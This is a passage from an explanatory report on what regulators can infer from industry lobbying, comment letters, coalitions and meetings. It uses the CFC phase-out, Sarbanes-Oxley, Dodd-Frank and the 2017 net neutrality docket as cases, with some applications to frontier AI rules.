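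The industry's opposition in 1980 was therefore a poor guide to the eventual cost. Admittedly, the substitutes DuPont had identified by then were too toxic or too expensive, and a sudden ban in 1980 would surely have been harder than one phased in over the 1990s. But EPA had proposed only a freeze, and the substitutes stayed off the market partly because no rule created demand for them. Firms that base a cost estimate on existing technology leave out whatever the rule itself will lead people to invent.

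### What the change of side told officials

DuPont's reversal was much better evidence than its earlier opposition about whether workable substitutes for CFCs were within reach. Suppose an official thought there was a 30% chance that DuPont would support limits if substitutes were within reach and a 3% chance if they were not, since DuPont would then be giving up a business with nothing to replace it. The likelihood ratio is 10, so an official who began with even odds would now put the chance of workable substitutes at 91%.

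These numbers are too generous for September 1986, when a company afraid of harsher rules might have accepted a freeze with no substitute ready. The industry's later concession that it could develop substitutes within five years was more informative, because it undercut its case for delay. DuPont's 1988 decision was stronger evidence still. By announcing that it would close down a product line, DuPont told its customers to look elsewhere, which no company does just to please a regulator. Lee Thomas, the head of EPA, correctly called the decision an "unmistakable signal" that substitutes could be available in the near future.

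DuPont's support showed that a phase-out was feasible, but its advice on the details still followed its interests. The company had wanted 20 to 30 years for the transition. In 1990 it urged Congress to be sceptical of claims that other technologies could already replace hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), the less damaging CFC substitutes that it planned to sell. Congress restricted HCFCs anyway. The support of large producers also did not show how the rule would affect smaller ones, especially in developing countries, which could not compete in the new markets and were the main losers.

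Some of DuPont's expected gain came from the design of the rule. In 1988, staff at the FTC, the US competition agency, pointed out that EPA planned to give the tradable permits to producers and importers in proportion to their 1986 output. The companies would then collect the higher prices that scarcity brought. In 1990 Congress imposed a tax that recovered part of this windfall. So officials who suspect a supporter's motives can adopt a good rule and still recover some of the supporter's profit from it.

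The public has also gained. Levels of ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica have fallen about a third of the way from their peak around 2000 to their level before the ozone hole, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The 2022 scientific assessment projects that, under current policies, ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic.

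The ozone hole's size in a single year is a poor measure of progress. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole among the weakest since 1992, but the 2026 hole was the largest in a decade, peaking at 10.5 million square miles (ABC News, *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade*, 2026). NOAA (2026), the US ocean and atmosphere agency, attributes the 2026 hole's size to the weather and considers the long-term recovery on track. According to research described in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), space debris and emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals used as industrial raw materials could delay recovery by up to a decade.

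DuPont expected to make money from the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that made the ozone layer's recovery possible. Its self-interest was a reason to check its claims about timing and alternatives, but not evidence against the limits. ACHR News' *Alliance urges continued support for Montreal Protocol* (2002) reports that the Alliance, formed to fight those limits, was by then urging governments not to weaken them. Its members had already moved away from CFCs, so they had little to lose from a strict phase-out elsewhere, but the phase-out was still good for the ozone layer.

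## Sarbanes-Oxley and the share prices of firms that wrote against the rules

The CFC makers' early warnings about cost took more than a decade to check. Share prices offer a much faster check, because investors buy or sell as soon as they expect a rule to help or harm a company. Some economists have compared the share prices of firms that commented on a rule with those of similar firms that didn't. The most thorough comparison covers the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a US law on corporate disclosure and governance.

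Congress passed the Act after the energy company Enron collapsed in October 2001 and accounting scandals came to light at WorldCom, Tyco and other large companies. Representative Michael Oxley introduced a bill in February 2002, Senator Paul Sarbanes followed in May, and Congress approved a combined version on 25 July. The law set up a board to oversee auditors, restricted the other services auditors could sell to their clients, and made senior executives certify their companies' financial reports. Its most disputed part, Section 404, requires managers to assess their company's internal controls, the procedures that keep its accounts accurate and its money safe.

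The Act mostly set out principles and left the details to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets. The SEC began proposing rules in August 2002, took comments on each, and finished the main ones by June 2004.

### Who wrote to the SEC

Hochberg, Sapienza and Vissing-Jørgensen (2008), in *A Lobbying Approach to Evaluating the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, collected 1,948 of these letters. They classed a letter as positive if the writer favoured the proposal or wanted something stricter, and negative if the writer opposed it or asked for delays or exemptions. They classed letters with mixed views, and a few that were hard to classify, as neutral, and the table leaves these out.

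| Writer | Letters on all rules | In favour | Against | Letters on the Section 404 proposal | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company managers and directors | 629 | 45 | 510 | 132 | 4 | 124 |
| Business and other non-investor groups | 216 | 35 | 157 | 39 | 2 | 32 |
| Investor groups, such as pension funds | 125 | 104 | 12 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Individuals | 240 | 189 | 30 | 20 | 9 | 7 |

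Accountants and lawyers wrote most of the other letters, and most of them objected too.

Congress meant the Act to protect investors, who mostly wrote about the rules in general rather than one company. Hochberg and colleagues therefore read the letters as evidence that shareholders expected the rules to be worth their cost. But investors' support was weakest for the most contentious proposal, which contained Section 404. Only three investor groups wrote about it, and fewer than half of the individuals who wrote about it were in favour. Most of the support was for other measures. For example, 49 of 52 individuals supported making executives certify the accounts. More than half of the investor groups' letters on disclosure concerned a related SEC rule on nominating directors, which was not part of the Act.

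Company managers didn't object to every rule either. Only one of nine company letters opposed putting reports of insiders' share dealings online. The few managers who wrote in favour of a rule may have been thinking of their shareholders, or they may have wanted an advantage over smaller firms. At least one chief executive of a large company favoured the Act because its disproportionate costs put smaller firms at a disadvantage.

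### Two reasons for a manager to object

A manager might object to these rules on the shareholders' behalf, because they would cost the company more than they were worth. But the rules might also make it harder for managers to waste company money or spend it on themselves, and then shareholders should want a rule their manager opposes. Economists call this conflict an agency problem. At the average firm whose managers opposed a disclosure rule, the top five executives together owned 1.4% of the shares. If such a firm spends a dollar on perks for those five, they lose 1.4 cents as shareholders and get the benefit of the whole dollar.

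Managers would probably object whether the rule helps or hurts shareholders, so their objection is almost no evidence of which it does. Hochberg and colleagues draw a narrower conclusion, that managers are more likely to write when a rule would affect their firm a lot. An objection is therefore a sign that a firm is exposed, but other evidence has to show whether its shareholders stand to gain or lose. The research on the 1974 accounting letters did the reverse, using estimates of firms' exposure to predict their positions.

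The economist Michael Jensen theorized that managers have the most scope to waste money in firms with high profits and few good projects to spend them on. The firms that objected to the disclosure rules fit this description. Their average return on assets was 7%, compared with roughly zero for firms that had not objected. Analysts expected their earnings to grow by 15% a year, against 23% for the others, and they had been on the stock market about twice as long. By one index, their company rules also gave managers more protection from shareholders.

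The governance index is the weakest part of this evidence. Once the model includes size, profitability, expected growth and industry, the index predicts objections to the disclosure rules only at the 10% significance level. Large, old, profitable companies can also afford to write more letters, as Hochberg and colleagues acknowledge about large companies.

They found a more direct sign of trouble in the 1990s. Firms that had opposed two earlier SEC reforms, on executive pay and on communication between shareholders, were later more likely to face a class action that the courts didn't dismiss. The link shrank by about two-fifths when the model also controlled for profitability, growth and governance.

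If firms really opposed the disclosure rules because of cost, their costs should have risen more than other firms' costs. Hochberg and colleagues tested this with audit fees. The objectors paid lower fees relative to their market value in 2001 than other firms did, and their fees rose less by 2004. Compared with similar firms, they showed no difference.

This makes unusually high costs a less likely motive, but audit fees are only part of the expense. In a 2006 survey by Financial Executives International, an association of company finance chiefs, firms with sales between $1 billion and $4.9 billion put the cost of complying with Section 404 at about $2.6 million a year. Less than a third of that was the auditor's fee for checking the controls. The rest went to the firms' own staff and outside help, which the audit-fee comparison leaves out.

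### What the shares did

Share prices offered a way to test the two explanations. As the Act became more likely to pass, the most exposed firms should have lost value relative to others if its main effect was to raise compliance costs, and gained if its main effect was to improve governance.

The median firm that opposed a disclosure rule was worth $2.7 billion, while the median firm that had not objected to any rule was worth $119 million. Large and small firms' shares often move differently for reasons unrelated to any law, so Hochberg and colleagues used each firm's size, industry and ratio of accounting value to market value to estimate its chance of objecting. They sorted the firms into 20 bands by this estimate and compared each objector with the other firms in its band. They didn't match firms on governance, because that would have removed part of the effect they were looking for.

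An objector's abnormal return is its share return minus the return of comparison firms. If an objector's shares fell by 10% while comparison firms' shares fell by 17%, its abnormal return would be plus 7 percentage points, even though its shareholders lost money.

Hochberg and colleagues sorted the rules into three groups, and the results differed between them.

| Group of rules | What it covered | Firms objecting | Abnormal return, February to July 2002 |
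|---|---|---|---|
| Enhanced disclosure | Internal controls, prompter reporting, the new auditing board | 196 | About 7 points |
| Corporate responsibility | Audit committees, executives' certification of accounts | 98 | No significant effect |
| Auditor independence | Limits on auditors' other services, rotation of audit partners | 31 | No significant effect |

Shares of firms that objected to the disclosure rules outperformed those of their comparison firms by about 0.29% a week over the 24 weeks before Congress passed the Act. This gap stopped growing at about the time of the vote. Roughly a third of it arose in eight trading days around four events that made the Act or its new auditing board more likely, including WorldCom's admission that it had overstated its earnings by $3.8 billion.

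The null result for auditor independence doesn't show that those rules had no effect. In a comparison of share portfolios, the 31 firms that objected to them gained slightly more than the objectors to disclosure rules, but with so few firms the gain could easily have been chance. Many firms had opposed more than one group of rules, so a further test separated the three kinds of objection. It attributed 8 points to disclosure, 2 statistically insignificant points to auditor independence and nothing to corporate responsibility.

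The size of the effect also depends on the study design. A 2007 version of the paper estimated a gain of about 10% over four and a half months. In the later version, the gain falls to about 6% when firms are matched on profitability and analysts' growth forecasts. When the sample leaves out 66 firms caught up in scandals at the time, the gain stays close to 7% in the firm-by-firm test but drops to about 5% in the portfolio test.

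If investors had been too optimistic about the Act, the objectors should have lost their gains once its costs became clear. Hochberg and colleagues found no reversal up to the end of 2004. The margin of error in their firm-by-firm test for this period is nearly 10 points either way, so the test could have missed a complete reversal. Another estimate, which adjusts for overall market movements, is more precise and makes a complete reversal unlikely.

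### Higher costs than the regulator expected

The companies that complained about cost were right that Section 404 would be expensive. In June 2003 the SEC estimated that it would cost companies $1.24 billion a year in total. Using the finance chiefs' 2006 survey, Hochberg and colleagues estimated $13.9 billion, about eleven times as much. The survey's respondents had an interest in giving high figures, but they would have had to exaggerate enormously to account for that difference.

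Even so, the firms that opposed the disclosure rules faced total costs of only about $1 billion a year, which at a 10% discount rate has a present value of 0.31% of their market value. If their shareholders' 7% gain is real, it far exceeded these costs.

The Act's net effect on the market as a whole is less certain. Hochberg and colleagues assume that firms that hadn't objected gained nothing from the Act but still paid for it, so they set the objectors' $230 billion gain against the costs of all firms. The result is a net benefit of $92 billion at a 10% discount rate and a net loss of $47 billion at 5%. They consider this calculation conservative because even a small benefit to the other 7,000 or so firms would make the net effect positive.

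### Gains compared with whom

The calculation depends on an assumption that can't be confirmed from share prices, because the Act applied to every comparable US company at once and left no unaffected group. The objectors did 7 points better than similar firms, but both groups could have lost value. If the Act had cost the objectors 1% of their value and everyone else 8%, the difference would be the same. This could have happened if the objectors were large, profitable firms that could easily absorb the costs. Hochberg and colleagues reply that firms a law barely affects have little reason to lobby against it, and that the difference remains when they match firms on size, profitability and growth. These are good answers to the idea that the objectors were the least affected firms, but they don't establish how the average firm fared.

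Zhang (2007), in *Economic consequences of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, tried to measure the Act's average effect by using foreign companies not traded in the United States to estimate how US shares would have performed without it. US firms did significantly worse than this benchmark around the key events. The findings of Zhang and of Hochberg and colleagues could both be right, since the Act might have hurt the objectors less than the average company.

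But many other events affected US share prices in the summer of 2002, and researchers disagree about which dates to count. Li, Pincus and Rego (2008) found positive returns around the Act's key events, especially for firms that had manipulated their earnings more. *The Sarbanes-Oxley act of 2002 and capital-market behavior* also reports that share prices rose when the Act became more likely to pass and fell when it became less likely. Leuz (2007) warned in a published reply to Zhang, *Was the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 really this costly?*, that several of the key findings might not be due to the Act. Leuz thought heavy costs were plausible but saw little evidence for them yet.

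Foreign companies listed in the United States come closer to providing the missing comparison, because the Act covered them but not companies from the same countries without a US listing. *Long-Term Effect of Sarbanes-Oxley on Cross-Listing Premia* concludes that the Act lowered the extra value investors placed on these companies. Smaller, riskier and more profitable firms lost the most, as did firms from well-governed countries. Fast-growing firms from badly governed countries may have gained.

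The timing of the letters is another weakness, because about 90% of them reached the SEC after Congress had passed the Act. They can explain earlier share price movements only if investors could already tell which firms the Act would affect. Hochberg and colleagues found that a few public facts about a firm partly predicted whether it would object. They also found no unusual price movement around the date a firm filed its letter, and concluded that the letters had not surprised investors. That is plausible, but there would also have been no unusual movement if investors never read SEC dockets.

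Firms doing well might also be more inclined to write letters, in which case good returns would have caused the objections. But that would not explain why the objectors' advantage stopped growing when the Act passed.

The findings are also weak evidence about small companies, since the objectors were mostly large. Chhaochharia and Grinstein (2007), in *Corporate Governance and Firm Value*, sorted firms by how far they already complied with the new rules. Among the firms with the most to change, large ones gained value and small ones lost it. Coates and Srinivasan (2014), in *SOX after Ten Years*, reviewed 120 papers and found that smaller companies had borne a disproportionate share of the Act's direct costs, though costs had declined over time. Surveys of informed people suggested that financial reporting had improved.

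Share prices also miss some of the Act's effects. Some companies left the stock market or never joined it because of the Act, and the value lost this way doesn't appear in the returns of those that stayed. Hochberg and colleagues also can't rule out that insiders lost as much as outside shareholders gained, in which case the Act would have transferred wealth without creating any.

The *Journal of Accounting Research* published the final paper in 2009 with a commentary, Karolyi's *Discussion of 'A Lobbying Approach to Evaluating the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002'* (2008). Karolyi surveyed earlier research on lobbying and found support for the paper's main assumption, that the firms most affected by a rule are the most likely to lobby. But factors specific to a firm, an industry or an issue can complicate the inference. For example, banks and financial trading firms made up more than a third of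 the objectors to the disclosure rules in the paper's data, probably because it was unclear at first whether the rules would apply to them. Some of those letters may reflect confusion about the rules' scope more than exposure to them.

### Pay disclosure and later governance rules

*Economic consequences of regulated changes in disclosure* (Lo, 2003) had applied much the same method to a smaller reform. In 1992 the SEC required each company to report its executives' pay in a single table, compare that pay with the company's share performance, and explain how it was set. Companies that lobbied against these rules earned excess returns of 6% over the eight months between the announcement and adoption. Those that lobbied harder had larger gains on days when the rules became more likely.

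Lo also found that the objectors' return on equity improved by 3% relative to comparison firms, and their return on assets by 0.5%. Higher profitability is harder to explain as a quirk of the stock market, although firms may differ in other ways that affect their later profits. Together with the Sarbanes-Oxley results, this suggests that managers' opposition to disclosure rules is often a poor guide to shareholders' interests. The two studies aren't fully independent, because they share a method and its main weakness.

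A more recent study by Qianzhou Du, Jiekun Huang, Pengfei Ye and Qiaozhi Ye covers 25 governance rules that the SEC proposed and completed between 2007 and 2023. They summarise it in *How Corporate Lobbying Can Undermine Governance Rulemaking* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025). They collected more than 6,000 letters and found that over 95% of those from listed companies sided with management, seeking either less oversight of managers or more freedom for them, compared with 23% of institutional investors' letters and 8% of individuals'. Listed companies thus habitually oppose stricter governance rules, so an official can learn very little from one more objection from them.

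The letters still had an effect. Du and colleagues traced it through the footnotes where the SEC cites comments when explaining changes to a rule. Company letters received 70% more citations than academics' letters, and the changes were more likely to match what the companies wanted.

They then examined share prices around the release of each final rule. When the SEC cited a company's letter in connection with a change that favoured management, the company's shares fell 0.72% over three days relative to the market. Shares of companies whose letters it did not cite rose 0.68%. This design avoids the timing problem in the Sarbanes-Oxley study, because the market reacted after the letters had arrived and the SEC had made its decision. However, the SEC chose which letters to cite, and the companies it cited may have differed from the rest in other ways.

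The firms that opposed the Sarbanes-Oxley rules had high profits, while the objecting firms in the newer study had low profits, and both papers treat their finding as a sign of agency problems. Agency problems could explain either finding, because high profits can give managers money to waste and low profits can result from waste. An explanation that fits both is hard to refute, so profitability is weaker evidence about managers' motives than it first appears. The other signs in the newer study, such as large cash holdings and a chief executive who also chairs the board, fit the agency explanation more directly.

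### Developers without share prices

Managers of an AI company have the same two kinds of reason to object. A rule requiring developers to disclose serious incidents would take up staff time and would also expose mistakes that managers would prefer to keep private. Officials can infer from an objection to such a rule that it would affect the company, but not that it would harm the company's owners or anyone else.

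Officials can also copy the audit-fee test without share prices by asking how much of what the rule requires a developer already does. If a company already tests its models as a proposed rule would require and records the results, the extra cost should be modest, so its objection probably has more to do with publicity, liability or loss of control. A company that would have to build a testing team from nothing has a more believable complaint about cost.

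The share price test mostly can't be used for frontier AI, because OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares when governments began proposing rules for it. Investors agree on a private company's value only when they put in new money. These funding rounds may be months apart, so nobody can isolate investors' reaction to a particular proposal.

A rule on the most advanced AI models would barely move the share prices of Google, Microsoft or Meta. Suppose compliance costs such a company $50 million a year. At a 10% discount rate, those costs have a present value of $500 million, or 0.025% of the value of a $2 trillion company, which is far too small to detect among ordinary daily price changes. There are also very few developers. Even with 196 objectors, Hochberg and colleagues measured an 8-point gain with a margin of error of nearly 5 points. With five firms whose returns varied as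 much, the margin would be about six times as wide.

Sarbanes-Oxley was meant to protect shareholders, so a rise in share prices was at least partly a measure of its benefits. A frontier AI rule would mostly protect people who own no shares in the developer, so even a perfect price test would miss most of its intended benefits.

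## Co-signed letters on nearly 350 federal rules

A letter signed by a company, a labour union and a civil liberties group looks more informative than another objection from a listed company, because the three seldom want the same thing. *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (Dwidar, 2021) examined co-signed comments on nearly 350 rules that federal agencies proposed between 2005 and 2015, and found that agencies responded more to letters from such diverse groups. The study measured the letters' influence on the rules, not whether they improved them.

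### Finding coalitions and scoring their influence

Most lobbying coalitions form for a single issue and publish no list of members, which makes them hard to study, so Dwidar treated organisations that signed the same comment as a coalition. She said on the Niskanen Center podcast *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* (2019), recorded before the study came out, that she began with a sample of interest groups active across all the main policy areas and then collected the rules they had commented on. The rules came from about 90 agencies, and health was the most common subject. The sample therefore represents organised lobbying better than it represents federal rules in general.

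Dwidar called a coalition organisationally diverse if it combined different kinds of organisation, such as Sony and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). A coalition was bipartisan if it combined groups that lean towards different parties, such as the ACLU and the National Rifle Association, which campaigns for gun rights. About 77% of coalitions were diverse in at least one of these ways, but few were diverse in both. She also looked at whether businesses took part and how well funded the members were.

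Dwidar's *Supplementary Materials* for a companion study describe twelve types of organisation, but organisations of different types can share interests. A union and an advocacy group, for example, may have wanted the same policies for decades. Dwidar found many coalitions of unions and advocacy groups, so a diverse coalition in her data often won't be an alliance of opponents.

She scored each coalition's influence with plagiarism-detection software, which looked for exactly matching phrases in its comment and the final rule. She first removed headings, footnotes, common words and word endings from the texts. The more language the comment and rule shared, the higher the coalition's score. The reasoning is that comments often propose precise wording, which agencies sometimes copy.

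A comment that quotes the proposal would share words with the final rule even if the agency had changed nothing. To check for this, Dwidar deleted such quotations by hand from about 225 comments, a full year's worth, and scored them again. The new scores had a correlation of about 0.92 with the old ones, so quotation probably didn't distort the results much. But a coalition that likes a proposal will still tend to describe it in the agency's own terms, and some of those terms will survive into the final rule, which may raise the comment's score.

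The score also gives every word equal weight. Dwidar defends her method partly by arguing, rightly, that tiny changes matter, since five extra words might outlaw religious discrimination. But her software would give a higher score to a paragraph of routine definitions than to those five words.

### Which coalitions agencies favoured

Final rules shared significantly more language with comments from organisationally diverse coalitions. Bipartisan and business-dominated coalitions had no such advantage. Coalitions had more influence when they were larger or better funded, and when the rule attracted little public attention. In 2019 Dwidar reported no advantage for coalitions with more resources, so the funding result may depend on how she ran the analysis.

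In the interview she called the size of diversity's effect "really striking." On this scale, a large effect means that the comment and the rule have many more phrases in common. The scale doesn't measure what share of a coalition's requests the agency granted, or how much those requests were worth.

The results on business and party are weaker than the result on diversity. Businesses rarely joined these coalitions, and most coalitions consisted of nonpartisan groups, sometimes with allies from one party. The study included so few business-led or bipartisan coalitions that it could easily have missed a real advantage for either kind.

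Businesses may also do well without partners. Fan and Yao's *Who Gets Heeded?* (2026) summarizes Yackee and Yackee (2006) as finding that business commenters influenced the content of final rules and other commenters did not. This is compatible with Dwidar's result. A company that can change a rule with its own letter has little reason to share the credit and negotiate a text with other groups.

Earlier research on coalitions was mixed. *Power to the Partner* (Dwidar 2022) lists four studies in which coalitions did no better than other lobbyists or did worse, and five in which they did better. The five, which include Nelson and Yackee (2012), suggest that a coalition's influence grows with its size and with how much its members agree. But agreement is hard to judge from outside, because a docket shows only the groups that stayed and signed.

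Dwidar's other work suggests that agencies also pay attention to who the partners are. Her *Coalitional Lobbying and Intersectional Representation in American Rulemaking* found that when groups representing women, people of colour, Native nations and the poor lobbied for their most disadvantaged members, joining a coalition didn't by itself give them more influence, but joining a diverse or well-funded one did. Her dissertation, *Power to the partner*, found that advocates for minorities gained influence from coalitions with more elite partners, while mainstream groups gained from coalitions in general. Agencies may therefore have been responding partly to prestige or expertise, which a coalition can have even if its members' interests don't conflict.

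### Coalitions as the unit to count

In *Chapter 5 Conclusion*, the end of a dissertation on public pressure campaigns, the political scientist Judge-Lord argues that researchers should count coalitions instead of individuals or organisations. The organisations that pay lawyers to write technical comments are often the same ones that collect form letters from the public, so comparing the two kinds of comment often means comparing two tactics of one campaign. A few large national groups also recruit most of the smaller ones, a pattern that Judge-Lord says Nelson and Yackee documented too.

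So a long coalition letter may reflect only a few independent decisions, even when all its names are real and no money has changed hands. Nelson and Yackee's work suggests that a larger coalition may have more influence, but it may do so without providing more evidence.

Judge-Lord measured success differently from Dwidar. *Chapter 3 Policy Influence* identified coalitions by computer, took a random sample of rules, and coded by hand whether each coalition got the outcome it wanted. This avoids treating shared words as success. The only clear predictor of success that a coalition could control was the number of its allies in Congress. Judge-Lord cautions that a rule's prominence may attract both campaigns and legislators, so the allies may not have caused the success.

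Kinnard's *Why Comment?* (2026) found that between 2010 and 2022 the SEC was no more likely to cite committee chairs or members of the majority party than other members of Congress. The agency responded more to higher-quality comments. Unlike Judge-Lord's result, which suggests that political weight matters, Kinnard's suggests that good arguments do. But Kinnard counted citations, and agencies also cite comments they reject.

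### Citations without changes

Tran and colleagues describe a study by Love (2026), *Hearing, not heeding*, that distinguishes citing a comment from acting on it. Love examined 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, it made no corresponding change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that a written reply helps an agency defend the rule in court while keeping the policy it wanted.

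This fits agencies' legal duty to answer significant comments. An agency may write a long, careful reply to a large company mainly because it expects the company to sue. Du and colleagues' citation counts are therefore weaker evidence of companies' influence at the SEC than their finding that the changes tended to match what the companies wanted.

Agencies find small requests easier to grant. *When Will They Listen?*, a study of rules with large economic effects, found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. Requests to clarify wording succeeded more than half the time, significantly more often than requests to change policy. Agencies gave their most detailed replies to objections about a rule's legal basis but rarely changed the policy in response, as Love's explanation would predict.

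Fan and Yao looked more closely, at individual obligations such as a deadline, an emissions threshold or a duty to report. They used a language model to extract each obligation from 36 EPA rulemakings from 2010 to 2022 and find the comments that addressed it. On a sample of 100 pairs, the model's matches agreed closely with their own blind reading. Seven of the rulemakings produced no usable obligations, which left 12,243 proposed obligations from the other 29.

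Commenters addressed only 684 of these. EPA revised 69% of the 168 obligations that at least five commenters addressed, and 51.5% of the rest. Within any one rulemaking the gap was smaller and could have been chance, so part of the overall gap probably arises because rules that attract many comments also change more. Most of EPA's revisions were to obligations that no commenter addressed, and the 168 obligations account for under 2% of the total.

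The side commenters took made no clear difference either. EPA revised 62.3% of the obligations that had at least one opponent and 68.3% of those that had at least one supporter. Some obligations had both, which blurs the comparison. Still, these figures give officials little reason to expect a rule to change where objections are loudest.

Fan and Yao also found that organisations were more prominent where EPA only tidied the wording than where it changed what firms had to do. This finding rests on 15 obligations with tidied wording and on a rough guess, based on each comment's title, about whether an organisation had sent it. When they applied a stricter test for organisations, there were too few left to compare.

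Their check on their own software is more useful here. The software sorted revisions by how similar the old and new texts were, and it divided 116 heavily discussed obligations evenly between minor edits and real changes. They then read all 116 without knowing the software's answers and asked whether a regulated firm would have to behave differently. They classed only 15 as minor edits, 100 as real changes and one as unchanged. Dwidar's software compared comments with rules rather than drafts with final versions, but it also measured wording, so it could have missed cases where an agency accepted an argument and put it in its own words.

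### Meetings at the Federal Reserve

If most revisions concern matters that no comment raised, something else must be prompting them. Fan and Yao mention several possibilities, including White House review, technical second thoughts and fear of lawsuits. Private meetings, which usually leave few public records, are another.

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, was an exception after the 2008 financial crisis. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 tightened financial regulation but left many of the details to agencies. The Federal Reserve's Board told all its staff to record their meetings about the new rules, and it published the logs. *Meetings, Comments, and the Distributive Politics of Rulemaking* (Libgober 2020) collected 904 of them, along with 7,709 comments. Listed companies had 614 meetings before the Board proposed a rule and another 643 while it was taking comments. They sent 736 comments.

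Libgober then examined share prices in the hours after the Board announced 52 proposed and 37 final rules. Each of these price changes followed a single press release, whereas the Sarbanes-Oxley estimates covered months in which much else happened. The study compared companies that had lobbied with competitors that had not, particularly those most similar in size, political spending and number of lawyers in senior posts. The table gives average returns relative to how much a share normally moves over the same length of time.

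| Companies | After a proposed rule (took part = met staff beforehand) | After a final rule (took part = commented) |
|---|---|---|
| Took part | About half a standard deviation above normal | Unsteady, but about half a standard deviation above normal by the third hour |
| Closest competitors that did not | A quarter to a third above normal | Nearly the same as those that commented |
| All competitors that did not | A sixth to a fifth above normal | Close to normal |

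Companies that had met staff before a proposal gained between $1.5 billion and $5 billion more than their closest competitors, while companies that had commented gained no more than theirs. An earlier study, *Lobbying with Lawyers*, credited banks' comments at the Federal Reserve with $7 billion in excess returns, but it compared commenting banks with nonparticipants generally. Much of the apparent benefit of commenting may therefore come from the choice of comparison group.

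Comments could also be effective without giving the commenters an advantage over rivals. If PayPal persuades the Board to exempt a type of payment company, a smaller rival of the same type benefits without commenting. Libgober did find that, of 215 comments from listed companies on the final rules, about three-quarters got at least partial agreement to one of their first three requests, though only 5% got all three in full.

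Libgober argues that meetings are valuable because of when agencies make their decisions. Dodd-Frank required the Board to ensure that the fees banks earn from debit card payments were reasonable. Visa representatives met the Board's staff about this in August 2010. In the autumn the staff surveyed 131 banks about their costs, then proposed capping the fee at 12 cents a transaction, the median cost in the survey. Several governors were uneasy about setting a price. The proposal drew 11,000 comments, congressional hearings and a repeal bill that nearly passed the Senate.

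The final rule kept the price cap but raised it to about 21 cents, a figure from the same survey. An official who read only the docket would see a fight over the level of the cap and would miss that the staff had chosen a cap over looser standards before the comment period opened.

The study doesn't prove that meetings caused the gains. Libgober describes the results as evidence that tests a theory, not as an estimate of what lobbying earns. Companies that were well prepared for new rules may have been more willing to meet regulators, or investors may have been relieved that the rules were milder than they feared. In a model with both comments and meetings, no estimate is distinguishable from zero.

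Other agencies' dockets are likely to omit at least as much. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Who Really Shapes SEC Rules?* covers more than 65,000 letters about 417 rules that the SEC proposed between 1995 and 2024. The views of well-resourced writers tended to appear in both the proposals and the final rules. A letter can't influence a proposal that is already public, so either these writers had reached the SEC earlier or the agency already agreed with them. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied more than 1,500 rules that went through White House review and found that lobbying during that review was also associated with changes to the rules.

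An official reading a frontier AI docket therefore needs to know who visited the agency before the proposal came out. A log of visits would help. The Federal Reserve's logs named everyone in the room but recorded little of what they said.

### Broad support as evidence of merit

None of these studies checked how well the rules worked. Dwidar's score would be the same whether the agency had copied a sensible sentence or a harmful one. Libgober's share prices reflect which companies investors expected to benefit, and one company's gain may be another's loss. The Board decided that PayPal and American Express fell outside the debit card rule, which gave them an advantage over Visa and Mastercard. We can't tell from their lobbying success whether this helped competition by strengthening newer rivals or will eventually give those rivals more market power than the companies they displaced.

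Dwidar thinks agencies have good reason to favour diverse coalitions. Different organisations bring different information, and the effort of settling their differences makes their joint letter more credible. Officials have thousands of comments to read and need some way to find the good ones.

The argument behind this is sound. Suppose an official wants to know whether an amendment would improve a rule or merely shift costs onto consumers. A manufacturer would sign a letter in favour with probability 0.8 in either case, so its signature is no evidence either way, and ten manufacturers' signatures would be no more informative than one. A consumer group would sign with probability 0.6 if the amendment improves the rule and 0.1 if it shifts costs. If both sign, the likelihood ratio is 6, due entirely to the consumer group's signature, and an official who began with even odds should now be 86%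 confident that the amendment is an improvement.

The official's inference depends on the consumer group refusing to sign a bad amendment. If the manufacturer had promised to support one of the group's other causes, the group might sign a cost-shifting amendment with probability 0.4. The ratio would then fall to 1.5 and the official's confidence to 60%. If the letter only asked for "clear and workable" requirements, the group would be equally likely to sign in either case, and the official would learn nothing from its signature.

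Earlier research that Dwidar cites found that groups also join coalitions to save money, get inside information or publicly support an ally. SMACNA's *About Coalition Lobbying*, a guide from a US association of sheet metal contractors, recommends coalitions because they make messages more uniform and signal that a whole industry is united. A united front is therefore partly a product of the lobbying.

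Opponents can also agree for very different reasons. Dwidar describes how environmental justice groups and oil industry associations together opposed a 2018 EPA change on the sale of petrol containing 15% ethanol, and eventually got the rule rescinded. Ethanol displaces oil, so the oil companies had a commercial reason to object whether or not the change would worsen air pollution. Their signatures therefore added nothing to the evidence about pollution that the environmental groups' signatures provided. Similarly, Judge-Lord notes that tribal governments often join environmental groups to oppose mining or drilling on public lands, but have separate objections about their sovereignty.

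Dwidar found that bipartisan coalitions, such as one between the ACLU and the National Rifle Association, had no measurable advantage. This gives some reason to doubt that agencies reward agreement between opponents, though there may have been too few of these coalitions to tell. Agencies may also have valued the range of expertise in diverse coalitions without caring much whether the members usually disagreed.

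An official can test a broad letter by asking what each signatory gave up to sign it. If an AI developer and a safety group both ask for serious incidents to be reported within 72 hours, the developer has accepted a reporting requirement and the safety group a delay, and each would have had reason to refuse a worse deal. The official should also ask who would bear the burden of the compromise, because two opponents can easily agree to shift it to a third party that didn't sign.

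## Net neutrality in 2017, with invented names and undisclosed funding

Officials must establish that signatories exist and who funds them before they can ask what each one gave up. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, received more than 22 million comments on its net neutrality proposal, and nearly 18 million of them were fake.

The proposal concerned net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all content equally. In 2015 the FCC had barred providers from blocking or slowing content and from charging websites for faster delivery. Supporters believed these rules kept the internet open, while broadband companies argued they discouraged investment. The companies sued and lost. The FCC repealed the rules in 2017 under a new president and a new chairman, Ajit Pai.

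The large providers had already made their position clear by going to court. The docket seemed to show what the public thought.

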